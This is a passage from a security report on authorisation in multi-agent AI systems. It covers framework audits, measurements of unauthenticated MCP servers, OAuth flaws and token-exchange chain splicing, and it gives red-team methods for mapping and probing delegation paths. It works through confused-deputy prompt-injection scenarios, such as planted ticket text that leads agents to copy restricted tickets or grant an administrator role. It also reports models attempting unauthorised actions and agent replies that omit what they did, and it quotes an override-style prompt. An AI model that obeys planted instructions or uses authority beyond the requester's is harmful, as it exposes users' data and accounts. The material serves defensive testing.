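They define the confused-deputy threat as the misuse of legitimate permissions that starts from injected content, which corresponds to the planted-instruction case. They did not test a weak requester such as Ben, although a framework that checks nothing would also carry out his requests.

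One audit tested LangGraph by running it with a script in place of the model. The script asked for tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran them. For CrewAI and AutoGen, the audit examined the code that executes tools, and for MCP it analysed the text of the July 2026 specification. It then compared all four with eight requirements of its own.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP specification |
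|---|---|---|
| Authority at every hand-off traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Hand-offs can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A credential works only for the holder it was issued to | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly, or no |
| Cancelling a permission takes effect promptly everywhere | No | Partly, or no |
| A complete, tamper-evident record of actions | No | No, or partly |
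| Software outside the model makes the decisions | No | Partly |

The double entries appear because the paper rates MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once in a comparison of security standards, and the ratings differ on three requirements.

The three frameworks have identical results because none has a component that decides whether an action is allowed, so each fails every test that needs one. MCP does better because it uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An MCP token names the server it is for, so a thief cannot use it at a different server. But the MCP specification has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent passes work to another.

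Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do. They derived the eight requirements themselves and report that the product meets all of them, as does a small broker they built for the paper. A different list might have made the frameworks look better, but the central finding is easy to check because the frameworks' code is public.

The frameworks were also never presented as authorisation systems, as the paper acknowledges. A general-purpose library cannot know which employees may read which tickets, and programming libraries often leave such decisions to the application. A framework could still require the developer to supply a rule before it runs a tool that changes anything. The audit is therefore better evidence of who is responsible for authorisation than of a defect in the frameworks.

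### A tool list and a check on each call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines LangChain, its companion LangGraph, the LlamaIndex framework, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular tool call is allowed, given the values the model has filled in.

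Suppose an online shop's agent reads customers' messages and can also change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The tool for changing the account is on the agent's list of allowed tools because the shop's owner sometimes needs it. Text planted in a customer's message leads the model to call the tool with an attacker's account number. The call passes a check against the list, and it passes a format check because the attacker's account number is as well formed as the owner's. To refuse the call, the software has to compare the account with those the shop has verified.

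Mellafe Zuvic tested this with a mock merchant system and a fixed output in place of a misled model. LangChain looked up the tool, checked the form of the input and changed the account. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. Developers can add human approval to LangChain, but its callbacks, which run a developer's code at certain points, cannot reliably block a call.

Stripe's toolkit has more protection because the developer can limit both the permitted actions and the access key. Within those limits, the public code passes on the amount, customer and other details as the model supplied them. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may refuse some of these requests. He does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products.

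The paper proposes a remedy called ScopeGate, a gate that checks each call against rules written by the operator. It blocked the change of account, all 48 prepared attempts to bypass the gate, and all 29 unauthorised calls made by a model that could see why earlier calls had failed. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value is never greater than a spending limit.

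ScopeGate works well where an operator can list the acceptable values in advance. It would not stop an unwanted refund if the recipient was on the list and the amount was under the limit. As published, its decision procedure does not use the requester's identity. Unless the operator loads different rules for each user, it would return the same decision for Ana and Ben on ticket 1, which is the problem Gallo identified with rules that ignore lineage.

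A missing check matters more when models make bad calls more often. Mellafe Zuvic cites his own companion study, which tested 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These rates count attempts, since the test environment blocked any real effect.

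### What a default does not settle

An audit of a framework's defaults can show what one version does if the developer adds nothing, and so what developers still have to build. It cannot show how many of them build it, or whether another component checks authorization instead. For example, a ticket system that receives the originating user's credentials will refuse a request for a ticket that user isn't allowed to see, even if the framework checks nothing.

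*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing in which every agent runs under its user's own account and token, and no agent has a privilege that its user lacks. This protects against requesters who try to use an agent to exceed their own privileges. An audit of the framework would miss this protection, because the operating system and the computing cluster provide it.

Padilla (2026) argues in *Exposed by Design* that missing authentication on MCP servers is a structural problem, because the usual way of creating a server produces one that accepts requests from anyone. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system already separates users. Remote connections need a login, but the first version of the specification, in November 2024, did not require one. Researchers have to examine servers in use to find out how many operators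 have added a login.

### The 7,973 public servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of MCP using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 addresses. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

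Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication to use their tools, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed key or token, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. A server without authentication that holds its own database credentials is an extreme weak-requester case, since it will act for anyone who can reach it.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records, including names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses.

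The percentages are based on addresses rather than independent services. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they removed 387 as duplicates, so the larger set probably contains many duplicates too. The search also missed servers on private networks, where a company would normally put something like the records agent.

Padilla's own measurement gives a higher figure. Across four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, and 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens instead, so the share with no authentication is lower, although the paper sometimes treats the two as the same. Only one scan counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%). Padilla also left out servers that rejected the test messages, which probably raised the share without OAuth.

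Of the servers found in the third scan, 41.6% were gone three days later, but only nine of the 41 that Padilla had rated most dangerous had disappeared. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands and required no login. He identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats, so some may run their commands in an isolated environment.

### Flaws in 119 servers that use OAuth

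Requiring a login does not help much if an attacker can obtain someone else's. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, with 325 confirmed flaws in total. (Their counts for each type of flaw add up to 335.)

The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register with a server without the operator's approval. An attacker registers a program and gives his own web address as the place to send the result of a login. He then sends the victim a link to the server's real login page. When the victim approves, the server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address without checking whether it belongs to a program the victim knows. The attacker exchanges the code for a token, uses the victim's account and passes every later check as the victim, as happened with the false identity in ServiceNow's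 BodySnatcher flaw.

Other flaws made this easier. On 72 servers, the approval page did not show where the result would go, and 81 servers did not properly enforce a safeguard that ties the login code to the program that requested it.

In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server also logged in to a second service on the user's behalf. Eighteen servers had flaws in how they connected the two logins. One of them, a database management tool, put the return address in data that passed through the second login and trusted it when it came back. An attacker who altered that data could make the server send them a real user's login code. Like Hardy's compiler, the server used its trusted position to send data to a destination that someone else had chosen.

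The researchers could test only servers with open registration, because enrolling by hand with each operator would have taken too long. They also excluded 316 servers behind company access controls. The sample therefore left out many of the better-protected servers, and every server in it had open registration, the feature that produced the most common flaw. The finding that every server had a flaw applies to these 119, not to the other OAuth servers.

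### Whose credentials agents use

A server can authenticate its callers correctly and still act with the wrong person's authority. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. Suppose Ana logs in to an MCP server for the ticket system, and the server stores her login. If Ben's agent then calls the server without the server checking who is calling, the server reads ticket 1 for Ben with Ana's permissions.

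Huang and colleagues built a tool that follows the code from each incoming request to any sensitive operation, looking for an authorisation check on that particular request. Where the code was unclear, the tool ran the server to see whether the operation went through. Of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or stored it and reused it for later requests.

This is the closest research has come to measuring shared authority, but it does not show how many servers an attacker could exploit. A stored login is less of a problem on a server that only its owner can reach. The researchers separately checked 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

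*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of the code of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. On a shared server, a personal token gives every user the access of the person who created it. The same happens in Copilot Studio when an agent uses its maker's credentials.

Most figures on the accounts that companies give their agents come from surveys run or sponsored by companies that sell identity products. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran with sponsorship from the vendor Aembit. The survey found that 43% of organisations run agents on shared service accounts, 36% give an agent its own identity, and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. Organisations could give more than one answer,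 and a company with a single agent on a shared account counts as much as one with hundreds.

Other vendor surveys report different figures because their questions differ. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or broad service accounts for agents, about half of Baron's figure for shared accounts alone. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata found that 44% used or planned to use fixed keys.

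There seem to be no published figures on agents that use their builder's credentials. Baron's 31% does not separate agents that act as the person asking from agents that act as the person who built them, and that difference determines whether Ben can read ticket 1. Copilot Studio shares the maker's credentials by default, so agents that act as their builder are probably common, but the default does not show how many makers keep it.

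## How testers map and probe delegation paths

The measurements of public servers show how often operators leave out a check, but a company that runs its own agents also needs to know which ones an outsider could steer and what the outsider could make them do. To find out, a tester maps who can pass work to whom, then tries the routes that look dangerous. Several organisations have published guidance on this, but most of it covers the dangers in more detail than the method.

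### What the published guides ask for

The most detailed guidance is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, by Ken Huang (2025) and many contributors. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The guide sorts the tests into 12 categories, and the one on groups of agents includes a confused-deputy test. The tester takes control of one agent, uses it to send requests that rely on another agent's higher privileges, and watches whether the unauthorised action goes ahead. The tester also checks whether the system notices an agent acting outside its role, and whether agents can tell genuine requests from forged ones. The last check would not help in the helpdesk case, because the triage agent really did send the message to the records agent.

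In a related test, testers feed an orchestrator hostile replies from the agents it manages. Unit 42's research assistant attacked the financial assistant in the same direction. In other tests, testers give an agent tasks beyond its permissions or check whether it keeps temporary privileges after finishing its task.

To run these tests, a tester must already know which agents to try them on. Huang acknowledges that testing agents' downstream actions by hand requires a map of the system, which testers can draw from its code or execution logs, but gives no steps for drawing one.

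OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Two of the ten entries directly concern delegation. Microsoft summarises "identity and privilege abuse" as exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or role chains to gain unauthorised access, and "insecure inter-agent communication" as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages where authentication or integrity checks are weak.

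Both helpdesk cases fit the entry on identity and privilege, but not the one on communication, because nobody forged or altered a message. A company could sign and encrypt every message between its agents and still be open to both attacks. The planted instruction also fits the entry on hijacking an agent's goal, which OWASP illustrates with hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. A tester who works through the list entry by entry might find that planted text can redirect the triage agent and that the records agent has more privileges than it needs, without testing the two together.

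OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the foundation's wider catalogue of threats to systems with several agents. In threat modelling, a team breaks a design into parts and asks what could go wrong at each. MAESTRO's *Overview* turns the OWASP guide into a repeatable method, in which teams examine each layer of a system and then look for threats that cross layers. The helpdesk attack crosses layers because the text enters through stored data and the hand-off happens in the agent software. The method produces a list of threats, but testers still have to find out which ones the running system allows.

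MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, gives testers common names for the steps of an attack, but they must establish separately whether a path exists. Huang's reading list includes a January 2025 post by NIST, the US standards agency, on testing whether agents can be hijacked. OWASP lists a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications for November 2026.

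### Drawing the map

A tester can build a procedure from these guides and from the weaknesses that past demonstrations exploited. The first step is to list every agent, the tools it can call and the credential behind each tool. The list should include unused agents, because an attack such as BodySnatcher can reach those too.

Next, the tester records who can start each agent and which agents can hand work to it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly advises companies to document which agents call which others, with what permissions and through which protocols. Its author, who is developing a protocol for delegated credentials, believes most teams have not done this but gives no figures.

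Code contains the hand-offs that developers wrote, but not those that a platform's settings allow. On ServiceNow, for example, a tester would also have to read the team lists and the discovery flags. Execution logs contain only past hand-offs, and an attacker may use one that hasn't happened yet. A tester can trigger some of these new hand-offs by giving the orchestrator a task that needs a tool its first agent lacks, and noting which agent it picks. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's account of the entry on identity, describes attackers who register fake agents under names such as "Admin Helper" so that other agents trust them. To check for this, a tester can register a harmless agent with a similar name and see whether others start sending it work.

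The tester then lists the text each agent reads and who can write it. AppOmni found agents particularly susceptible when their job involves reading a field that someone other than the current user filled in, so these fields are a good place to start. Agent cards, tool results and settings files belong on the list too, because each has been used to inject instructions in an earlier demonstration.

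Stores that several agents share need separate treatment, because one agent can pass work to another through a memory, a notes file or a ticket even if neither can call the other. For each store, the tester draws an arrow from every agent that can write to it to every agent that reads it. Huang includes a test in which the tester changes an entry in a shared knowledge base and follows the effect from agent to agent.

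Finally, the tester marks each arrow along which authority rises, meaning the receiving agent can do something the sending agent cannot. The tester has to compare the agents' tools as well as their accounts, as AppOmni's ticket test showed. The O'Reilly article proposes asking at each hand-off whether somebody explicitly granted the access or the receiving agent just inherited it. In its example, an analyst's assistant with access to a customer database asks another agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent then works on customer records, although no policy gave it access to them.

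How much of this a tester can do depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A tester working for a sole owner can read every setting and log. When other companies own some of the agents, he usually sees only his own side and needs permission to attack those agents. He can still build a hostile stand-in for an outside agent and connect his own agent to it, as Unit 42 did.

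### Five agents and twenty arrows

Suppose the helpdesk adds three agents to the triage and records agents, and the platform lets all five find one another. Ordinary staff can start a conversation with the triage agent or the search agent, and administrators can start one with any of the five. The records agent now runs with the permissions of whoever started the task. The tester's inventory looks like this:

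| Agent | Text it reads | Who can write that text | What it can change | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Tickets | Any member of staff | Nothing | The user's |
| Search | Web pages | Anyone | Nothing | None |
| Records | Tickets | Any member of staff | Tickets | The user's |
| Mail | Requests from users and agents | Its callers | Sends e-mail to any address | The helpdesk's mailbox |
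| Accounts | Requests from users and agents | Its callers | Passwords and roles | Its own service account |

Each of the five agents can hand work to the other four, which gives 20 arrows. Twelve of them lead to the records, mail or accounts agent. Each of these can change something that no other agent can, so all twelve arrows lead to an agent with authority the sender lacks.

The dangerous paths start at text that an outsider can write and end at a tool that changes something. The triage, search and records agents read such text, and the records, mail and accounts agents can change things, which makes nine combinations. One of these needs no hand-off, because the records agent can both read a planted ticket and update a ticket.

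In each of the other eight combinations, the request can travel directly or through some of the three remaining agents. There is one direct route, three routes with one agent in between, six with two and six with three, which makes 16 routes for each combination and 128 for all eight. Testing the direct routes first makes sense, but a longer route may succeed where a direct one fails, because an agent in the middle may reword the request.

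AppOmni advises splitting agents into teams that cannot call each other. A team of two has 2 arrows and a team of three has 6, so 8 of the 20 survive. There are ten ways to choose the team of two. All of them leave 8 arrows, but the number of dangerous combinations they leave varies from three to five. These two splits leave three:

| Team of two | Team of three | Paths that survive | Worst result |
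|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, search | Records, mail, accounts | Records alone; records → mail; records → accounts; records → mail → accounts; records → accounts → mail | Text in a ticket makes its author an administrator |
| Mail, accounts | Triage, search, records | Records alone; triage → records; search → records; triage → search → records; search → triage → records | Text in a ticket or web page alters a ticket, or copies one ticket into another |

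Putting the two read-only agents in their own team leaves the records agent, which also reads tickets that staff have written, next to the agent that assigns roles. Separating the mail and accounts agents instead leaves the same number of arrows, but the worst result is much less severe. The triage agent can then no longer have a reply sent, so a person has to ask the mail agent to do it. Neither split prevents the original attack, in which ticket 1 ends up in ticket 2.

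The tester can use the same map for the weak-requester case. Before the split, Ben could ask the triage agent for an administrator role, and it could pass his request to the accounts agent, which acts under its own account. Both splits close this route, because Ben can talk only to the triage and search agents, and neither can reach the accounts agent any more. If the records agent is on their team, Ben can still reach it, but it uses his own permissions.

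A shared store can reopen the route for planted text. Suppose the mail and accounts agents have a team of their own, and each night the accounts agent carries out every request marked "approved" in the ticket system. Ben writes a ticket that asks for an administrator role and includes instructions to approve it. Ana asks the triage agent for a summary, and the planted text leads it to have the records agent approve the ticket with Ana's permissions. The accounts agent gives Ben the role that night. The platform's settings still list eight arrows, so to find the ninth, the tester has to notice that the records agent writes to tickets and the accounts agent now reads them.

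The inventory also lists the search agent as harmless, which is correct only if the agent is limited to a fixed list of sites. Fetching a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site, so an agent that can open any address can leak the company's confidential text by putting it in the address. The search agent would then have an outside effect too, and neither split separates it from the triage agent, which can read confidential tickets when an administrator is using it.

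### Tools that draw the graph

A tester can map five agents by hand, but larger systems need software. Agentic Radar, an open tool from the security company SplxAI, produces a graph of a system's workflow, a list of the tools its agents use, and a table matching those tools with known vulnerabilities. Huang's list of its features does not include the credential behind each tool, who may start each agent, or who can write to the sources it reads. A tester would have to add these before marking where authority increases.

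The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes another tool, TITO, which looks for threats in the code of agent systems and classifies them using MAESTRO. Threat models go out of date when the system changes, so developers can set TITO to run automatically whenever they change their code. The post's author built TITO, so the post is not independent evidence of how much the tool finds.

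Any tool that works only from code will miss some arrows. A scanner could have read the code of both agents in AppOmni's test without finding a connection, because the platform connected them at run time. Neither agent's code mentions the other in the approved-tickets path, so a scanner would miss that arrow too unless it compared the stores that each agent reads and writes.

Other tools send attacks and leave the mapping to the tester. PyRIT, an open framework from Microsoft, sends series of prompts and scores the replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* reports that PyRIT does not run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its rules. It can therefore help measure how often a model agrees to an attacker's request, but not how often the requested action is carried out. AgentDojo, a test environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test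 cases, checks what the agent actually did, using simulated e-mail and banking systems. But those systems have their own tools and permissions, so its results are of little use for judging the paths in the tester's system.

### Probing a path with two accounts

Once testers have a map, they try its paths in a protected environment, as Huang recommends. This environment needs the same model, teams, credentials and approval settings as the live system, because a difference in any of them can open or close a path. Testers can practise beforehand under controlled conditions on FinBot, an application that OWASP (2025) provides.

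The planted-instruction test needs two accounts with different privileges, like those in AppOmni's ticket test, and a harmless outcome that can't be mistaken for anything else. The tester can create ticket 1 with a unique phrase in it and restrict it to administrators. From the low-privilege account, the tester creates ticket 2 with the planted request, then uses the administrator's account to ask the triage agent for a summary of ticket 2. If the low-privilege account can then read the phrase in ticket 2, the path works.

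Other paths need different markers. To test the mail agent, the tester can have it send a message to a mailbox he owns. To test the accounts agent, he can create a role with no permissions and check whether the agent assigns it to an account.

The tester should also make the same request without the planted text. Otherwise, if the agent sometimes quotes one ticket in another unprompted, the tester might blame the planted text for what is a different fault.

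He tests the weak-requester case by sending the same request from both accounts. Only Ana should receive ticket 1. If neither Ana nor Ben receives it, the test reveals little about permissions, because the model may have refused both requests or a tool may have failed.

The wording of the request also matters. One of Huang's example prompts for hijacking an agent includes the sentence "Bypass all approval steps." A model that refuses this may still carry out a polite request for the same action, so a tester who tries only the conspicuous version could wrongly report that the system is safe. Ordinary-sounding requests matter most in the confused-deputy test, but Huang gives no example prompts for it.

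### How many runs a test needs

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a path is closed. Huang warns that agents can act differently when given identical inputs, and recommends recording the percentage of attempts that succeed. He leaves the number of attempts to the tester.

If an attack works with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

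1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 5% of the time, 58 runs give a 94.9% chance of seeing it and 59 runs give 95.2%. A tester who wants a 95% chance therefore needs 59 runs. The number rises quickly for rarer attacks:

| How often the attack works | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same formula, an attack that works 25% of the time has a 5.6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failed runs don't rule out an attack that works that often. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who may be able to plant the same text in many places. If Ben's text works 5% of the time and agents process 100 tickets that contain it, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%.

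These figures apply to one wording on one path and assume that every run starts from the same state. If an agent remembers earlier attempts, or planted text stays in a shared store between runs, the runs are not independent. Wording can also make a large difference, so 59 refusals of one prompt don't show that the model would refuse another. Testing all nine combinations in the helpdesk example would take 531 runs per wording, compared with 177 for the three that remain after a good split.

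Testing each hand-off separately takes fewer runs than testing the whole path. Suppose planted text gets past the triage agent 20% of the time, and the records agent then acts on the resulting message 25% of the time. The whole path works 5% of the time, so a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Testing the hand-offs separately takes 14 runs for the first and 11 for the second, with about a 92% chance of seeing both succeed. But the tester has to give the records agent the message the triage agent would actually send, and may not know that message until the first hand-off succeeds. A run of the whole path should still confirm the result.

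### Confirming the result and reconstructing the chain

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. The reply may leave out an action, as in the peer-agent attacks by Lupinacci and colleagues, or report one that failed or that the agent never attempted. The tester should therefore check the records of the system where the action would have happened, such as the ticket system's history or the mail server's log.

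The end system's log shows that an account updated ticket 2, but the tester also needs to know how the request got there. According to the O'Reilly article, a company should log which agent started the task, what permissions it passed on, which sub-agents it called and what each one accessed. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by its chain of principals, the operation, the target and its arguments, together with the delegated scope, the session and the evidence of provenance. For the copying of ticket 1 into ticket 2, a log that combined both lists would contain entries like these:

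| What the log records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task number, the same in every system | 4182 |
| Original request | Summarise ticket 2 |
| Originating user | Ana |
| Agents, in order | Triage, records |
| Permissions passed on | Read and update any ticket |
| Credential used | Ana's |
| Operation and target | Update ticket 2 |
| Text read earlier in the task | Ticket 2, written by Ben; ticket 1 |

Most of these entries look normal. The sign of trouble is that Ana asked for a summary and the records agent made an update after the agents read Ben's text. An ordinary ticket history would show only the update and Ana's name. A shared service account makes the history even less useful because, according to the O'Reilly article, the actions of all the agents that share it look the same.

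The task number lets the tester join log entries from different systems. In Huang's test, the tester starts a chain of actions and checks whether the logs connect the agent's first action to what the final tool did. Huang considers this the most complex part of end-to-end testing, because agents can trigger too many kinds of tools and actions for one general method to trace them all. Chains that cross company boundaries are even harder to trace, since each company may keep its own task numbers and logs.

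Huang also recommends checking whether an agent can alter or delete logs using its own permissions. If it can, planted text could lead it to remove the evidence, so the tester should rely on records that no agent in the chain can write to. Another of Huang's tests checks the logs for sensitive data. Recording the full arguments of each call conflicts with this test, because the log entry for the update would hold another copy of ticket 1. A log can avoid this by storing a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. The tester can then confirm what the agent copied without the log revealing the text.

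### Retesting after a repair

How much retesting a repair needs depends on whether it changed the model's behaviour or a check outside the model. If developers rewrote the agent's instructions, added a filter or switched models, the attack may be rarer but still possible. An attack that worked in 12 of 20 runs before the repair might now work in 5% of runs, and a tester would again need 59 runs to have a good chance of seeing it. Testers should also try new wordings, because the repair may have stopped only the old ones.

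If developers added a permission check, the tester can examine it by replacing the model with a script that always requests the forbidden action, as Dantuluri and Sundi did when they tested LangGraph. A check that follows fixed rules gives the same result for the same request, so one run for each combination of user, action and target is enough. The tester should also include actions that ought to succeed, such as Ana closing ticket 2, because a check that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

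The tester also has to redraw the map after a repair, since a repair can close one path and leave another to the same tool. Successive repairs to Anthropic's pipeline, for example, did not stop Elad Meged. Changes unrelated to security can open paths too. If a sixth agent joins the team of three in the helpdesk example, the number of arrows rises from 8 to 14. With ServiceNow's default settings, publishing the agent to a chat assistant that the team already uses is enough to add it to the team.

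## Tests of credentials that narrow at each hand-off

Researchers can also use a script in place of the model to test credentials that carry less authority each time one agent passes work to another. Such credentials replace a single token shared by every agent in the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi, who found no authorisation checks in three agent frameworks, built a shared-token system as a baseline. Their main agent held one broad bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, and passed it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. Only the model's own reasoning could stop a requested action. Attacks based on the four threats from their audit all succeeded.

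The baseline was deliberately built without protections, so its failure doesn't show how often real systems fail. It does combine two weaknesses that need different remedies: the token allows far more than the task requires, and too many parties can use it. At the helpdesk, Ana's token would let the triage agent, the records agent and anyone who found a copy in a log read and update every ticket, although the task is only to summarize ticket 2.

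### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), usually called RFC 8693, describes a method for replacing tokens along a chain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2020. An agent sends a token it holds to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and receives a different one for the next step. The request can contain both a subject token, which represents the person the work is for, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token.

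Suppose Ana asks for a summary of ticket 2, and the triage agent needs the records agent to fetch it. The chain could use three tokens:

| Token | How an agent gets it | Subject | Service that should accept it | Scope | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana signs in to the triage agent | Ana | Triage agent | Read and update tickets | None |
| 2 | The triage agent exchanges token 1 | Ana | Records agent | Read tickets | Triage agent |
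| 3 | The records agent exchanges token 2 | Ana | Ticket system | Read tickets | Records agent, then triage agent |

The main contents of token 3 would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1791368100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, `aud` (audience) is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `act` entry identifies the current actor, and the entry inside it identifies an earlier actor. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so an agent cannot edit the scope.

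Under the standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the top-level entries and the current actor, and the earlier actors are "informational only". The ticket system can therefore take account of Ana and the records agent but not the triage agent. Because the intersection rule counts all three, the authorisation server would have to work out the intersection before issuing token 3 and write it into the scope. Jones mentions that a new token might have a narrower scope, but leaves that decision to each server's policy.

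An agent can also send a subject token without an actor token. The new token then identifies only Ana, and the ticket system cannot detect that an agent is involved. Jones calls this impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server might not record the actor. If the server doesn't check who is asking for an exchange, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

When Ben asks for ticket 1, token exchange produces tokens with him as their subject, so the ticket system applies his permissions and refuses. But this protects ticket 1 only if the records agent uses the token. Gallo proves that a confused deputy remains possible if an agent may choose freely among the credentials it holds. For example, if the records agent also has its own service account, it could use that account to fetch ticket 1 for Ben.

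The planted text in ticket 2 fails too, because copying requires an update and token 3 allows only reading. But the triage agent requested that read-only scope. If it read ticket 2 before requesting token 2, Ben's text could lead it to request update permission too, which Ana has. The software around the model should therefore fix the scope before the model reads anything Ben could have written.

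### Limiting where a token works and who can use it

An audience restriction limits a token to the service it is meant for. RFC 8707, an OAuth extension, lets an agent specify that service when it requests a token. The restriction matters most when a server forwards the token it received instead of getting its own. If the ticket system accepted a forwarded token, anyone who obtained a token meant for the server in front of it could use the ticket system directly. The June 2025 revision of MCP's rules banned this forwarding, known as token passthrough, and required a server to get a separate token for any service behind it. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the July 2026 revision requires every token to be for one specific server.

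Jones explains that the scopes of a token issued for several services apply at all of them, so the number of rights is the number of scopes multiplied by the number of services. Suppose a task needs to read payroll records and update tickets. A single token with read and update scopes for both systems grants four rights, including the right to change payroll records. Two separate tokens, one for each system, grant only the two rights the task needs.

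Scopes are also coarse. A label such as "tickets:read" covers every ticket, so a misled agent with token 3 could still read ticket 1, but not copy it. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace the label with a structured description, which could permit reading only ticket 2. The ticket system would then refuse the first step of the planted request.

Sender-constrained tokens address theft. The authorisation server ties the token to a secret key that only the intended holder has, and the holder proves it has the key whenever it uses the token. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key. OAuth can do this with certificates on the network connection or with a signed proof in each request, a method called DPoP.

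In both helpdesk cases, though, the records agent rightfully holds its token, so it has the key and passes the check each time. Gallo notes that sender-constrained tokens establish who may present a credential but not whether its use continues the request that caused it. A broad sender-constrained token therefore does not stop either confused-deputy attack.

### Splicing two chains together

The signature on token 3 does not show that each recorded hand-off took place. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth group, describes how an attacker could build a false chain from genuine tokens.

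Suppose an attacker controls the triage agent, which holds Ana's token. He also gets a valid credential for the mail agent, either from a shared log or by controlling that agent too and having it sign in. He sends the authorisation server Ana's token as the subject token and the mail agent's credential as the actor token. If the server only checks each one separately, it will find both genuine and issue a signed token that lets the mail agent act for Ana, even though nobody sent that agent any of her work.

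The splice could matter even though earlier actors are informational. The write-up argues that companies use the recorded chain in audits, so a false one could put the blame on the wrong agent. A better reason is that the mail agent is the current actor in the spliced token, and services may take the current actor into account, so the splice could affect access if the mail agent can do something for Ana that the triage agent cannot.

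This argument is based on the text of the standard and was not tested against a product. Chiradeep (2026), who raised the issue, also cited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's identity service as a real-world precedent. Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, objected that unsigned tokens and a missing check on the customer's identity had caused that flaw. Chiradeep agreed that the connection was weaker than he had first suggested.

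The standard already lets a subject token include a `may_act` entry that identifies who may act for its subject, and the server can refuse anyone else. The server could also require the subject token's audience to match the actor. Token 1 is for the triage agent, so the mail agent's credential would fail that test. But an attacker could first ask the server for a version of Ana's token addressed to the mail agent. Chiradeep considers this the most worrying case. To prevent it, the server also needs a policy on which agents may hand work to which others, and a tester's map of permitted arrows would be a good starting point.

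Lombardo thought no single rule would fit every system, and that the risk should be assessed separately for each authorisation server. Chiradeep replied that, to his knowledge, no mainstream server checks the integrity of the chain, because nobody had told the developers to do so. He asked only that the specifications describe the attacks. That seems reasonable, since developers cannot assess a risk they haven't heard of. His stricter proposals have drawbacks, because every hand-off would need a call to the server and an outage there would stop all delegation.

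### Standards in progress

The IETF's OAuth group is also working on tokens for chains inside one organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that lasts minutes at most. When a request arrives from outside, the service that receives it exchanges the caller's ordinary token for a transaction token, which contains the user's identity, the purpose of the request and any details that must not change along the way. Every later service in the chain uses the same token. The group had reached consensus on the draft by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December.

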